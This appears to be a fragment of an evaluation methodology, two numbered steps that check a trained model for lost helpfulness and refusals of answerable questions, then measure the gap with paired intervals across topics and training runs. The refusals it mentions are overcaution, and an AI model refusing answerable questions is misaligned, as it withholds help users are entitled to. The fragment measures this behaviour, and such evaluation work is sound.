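7. Look for losses in helpfulness and for refusals of answerable questions.
8. Convert the gap into a number of questions, then look for a paired interval, resampling by topic and more than one training run.
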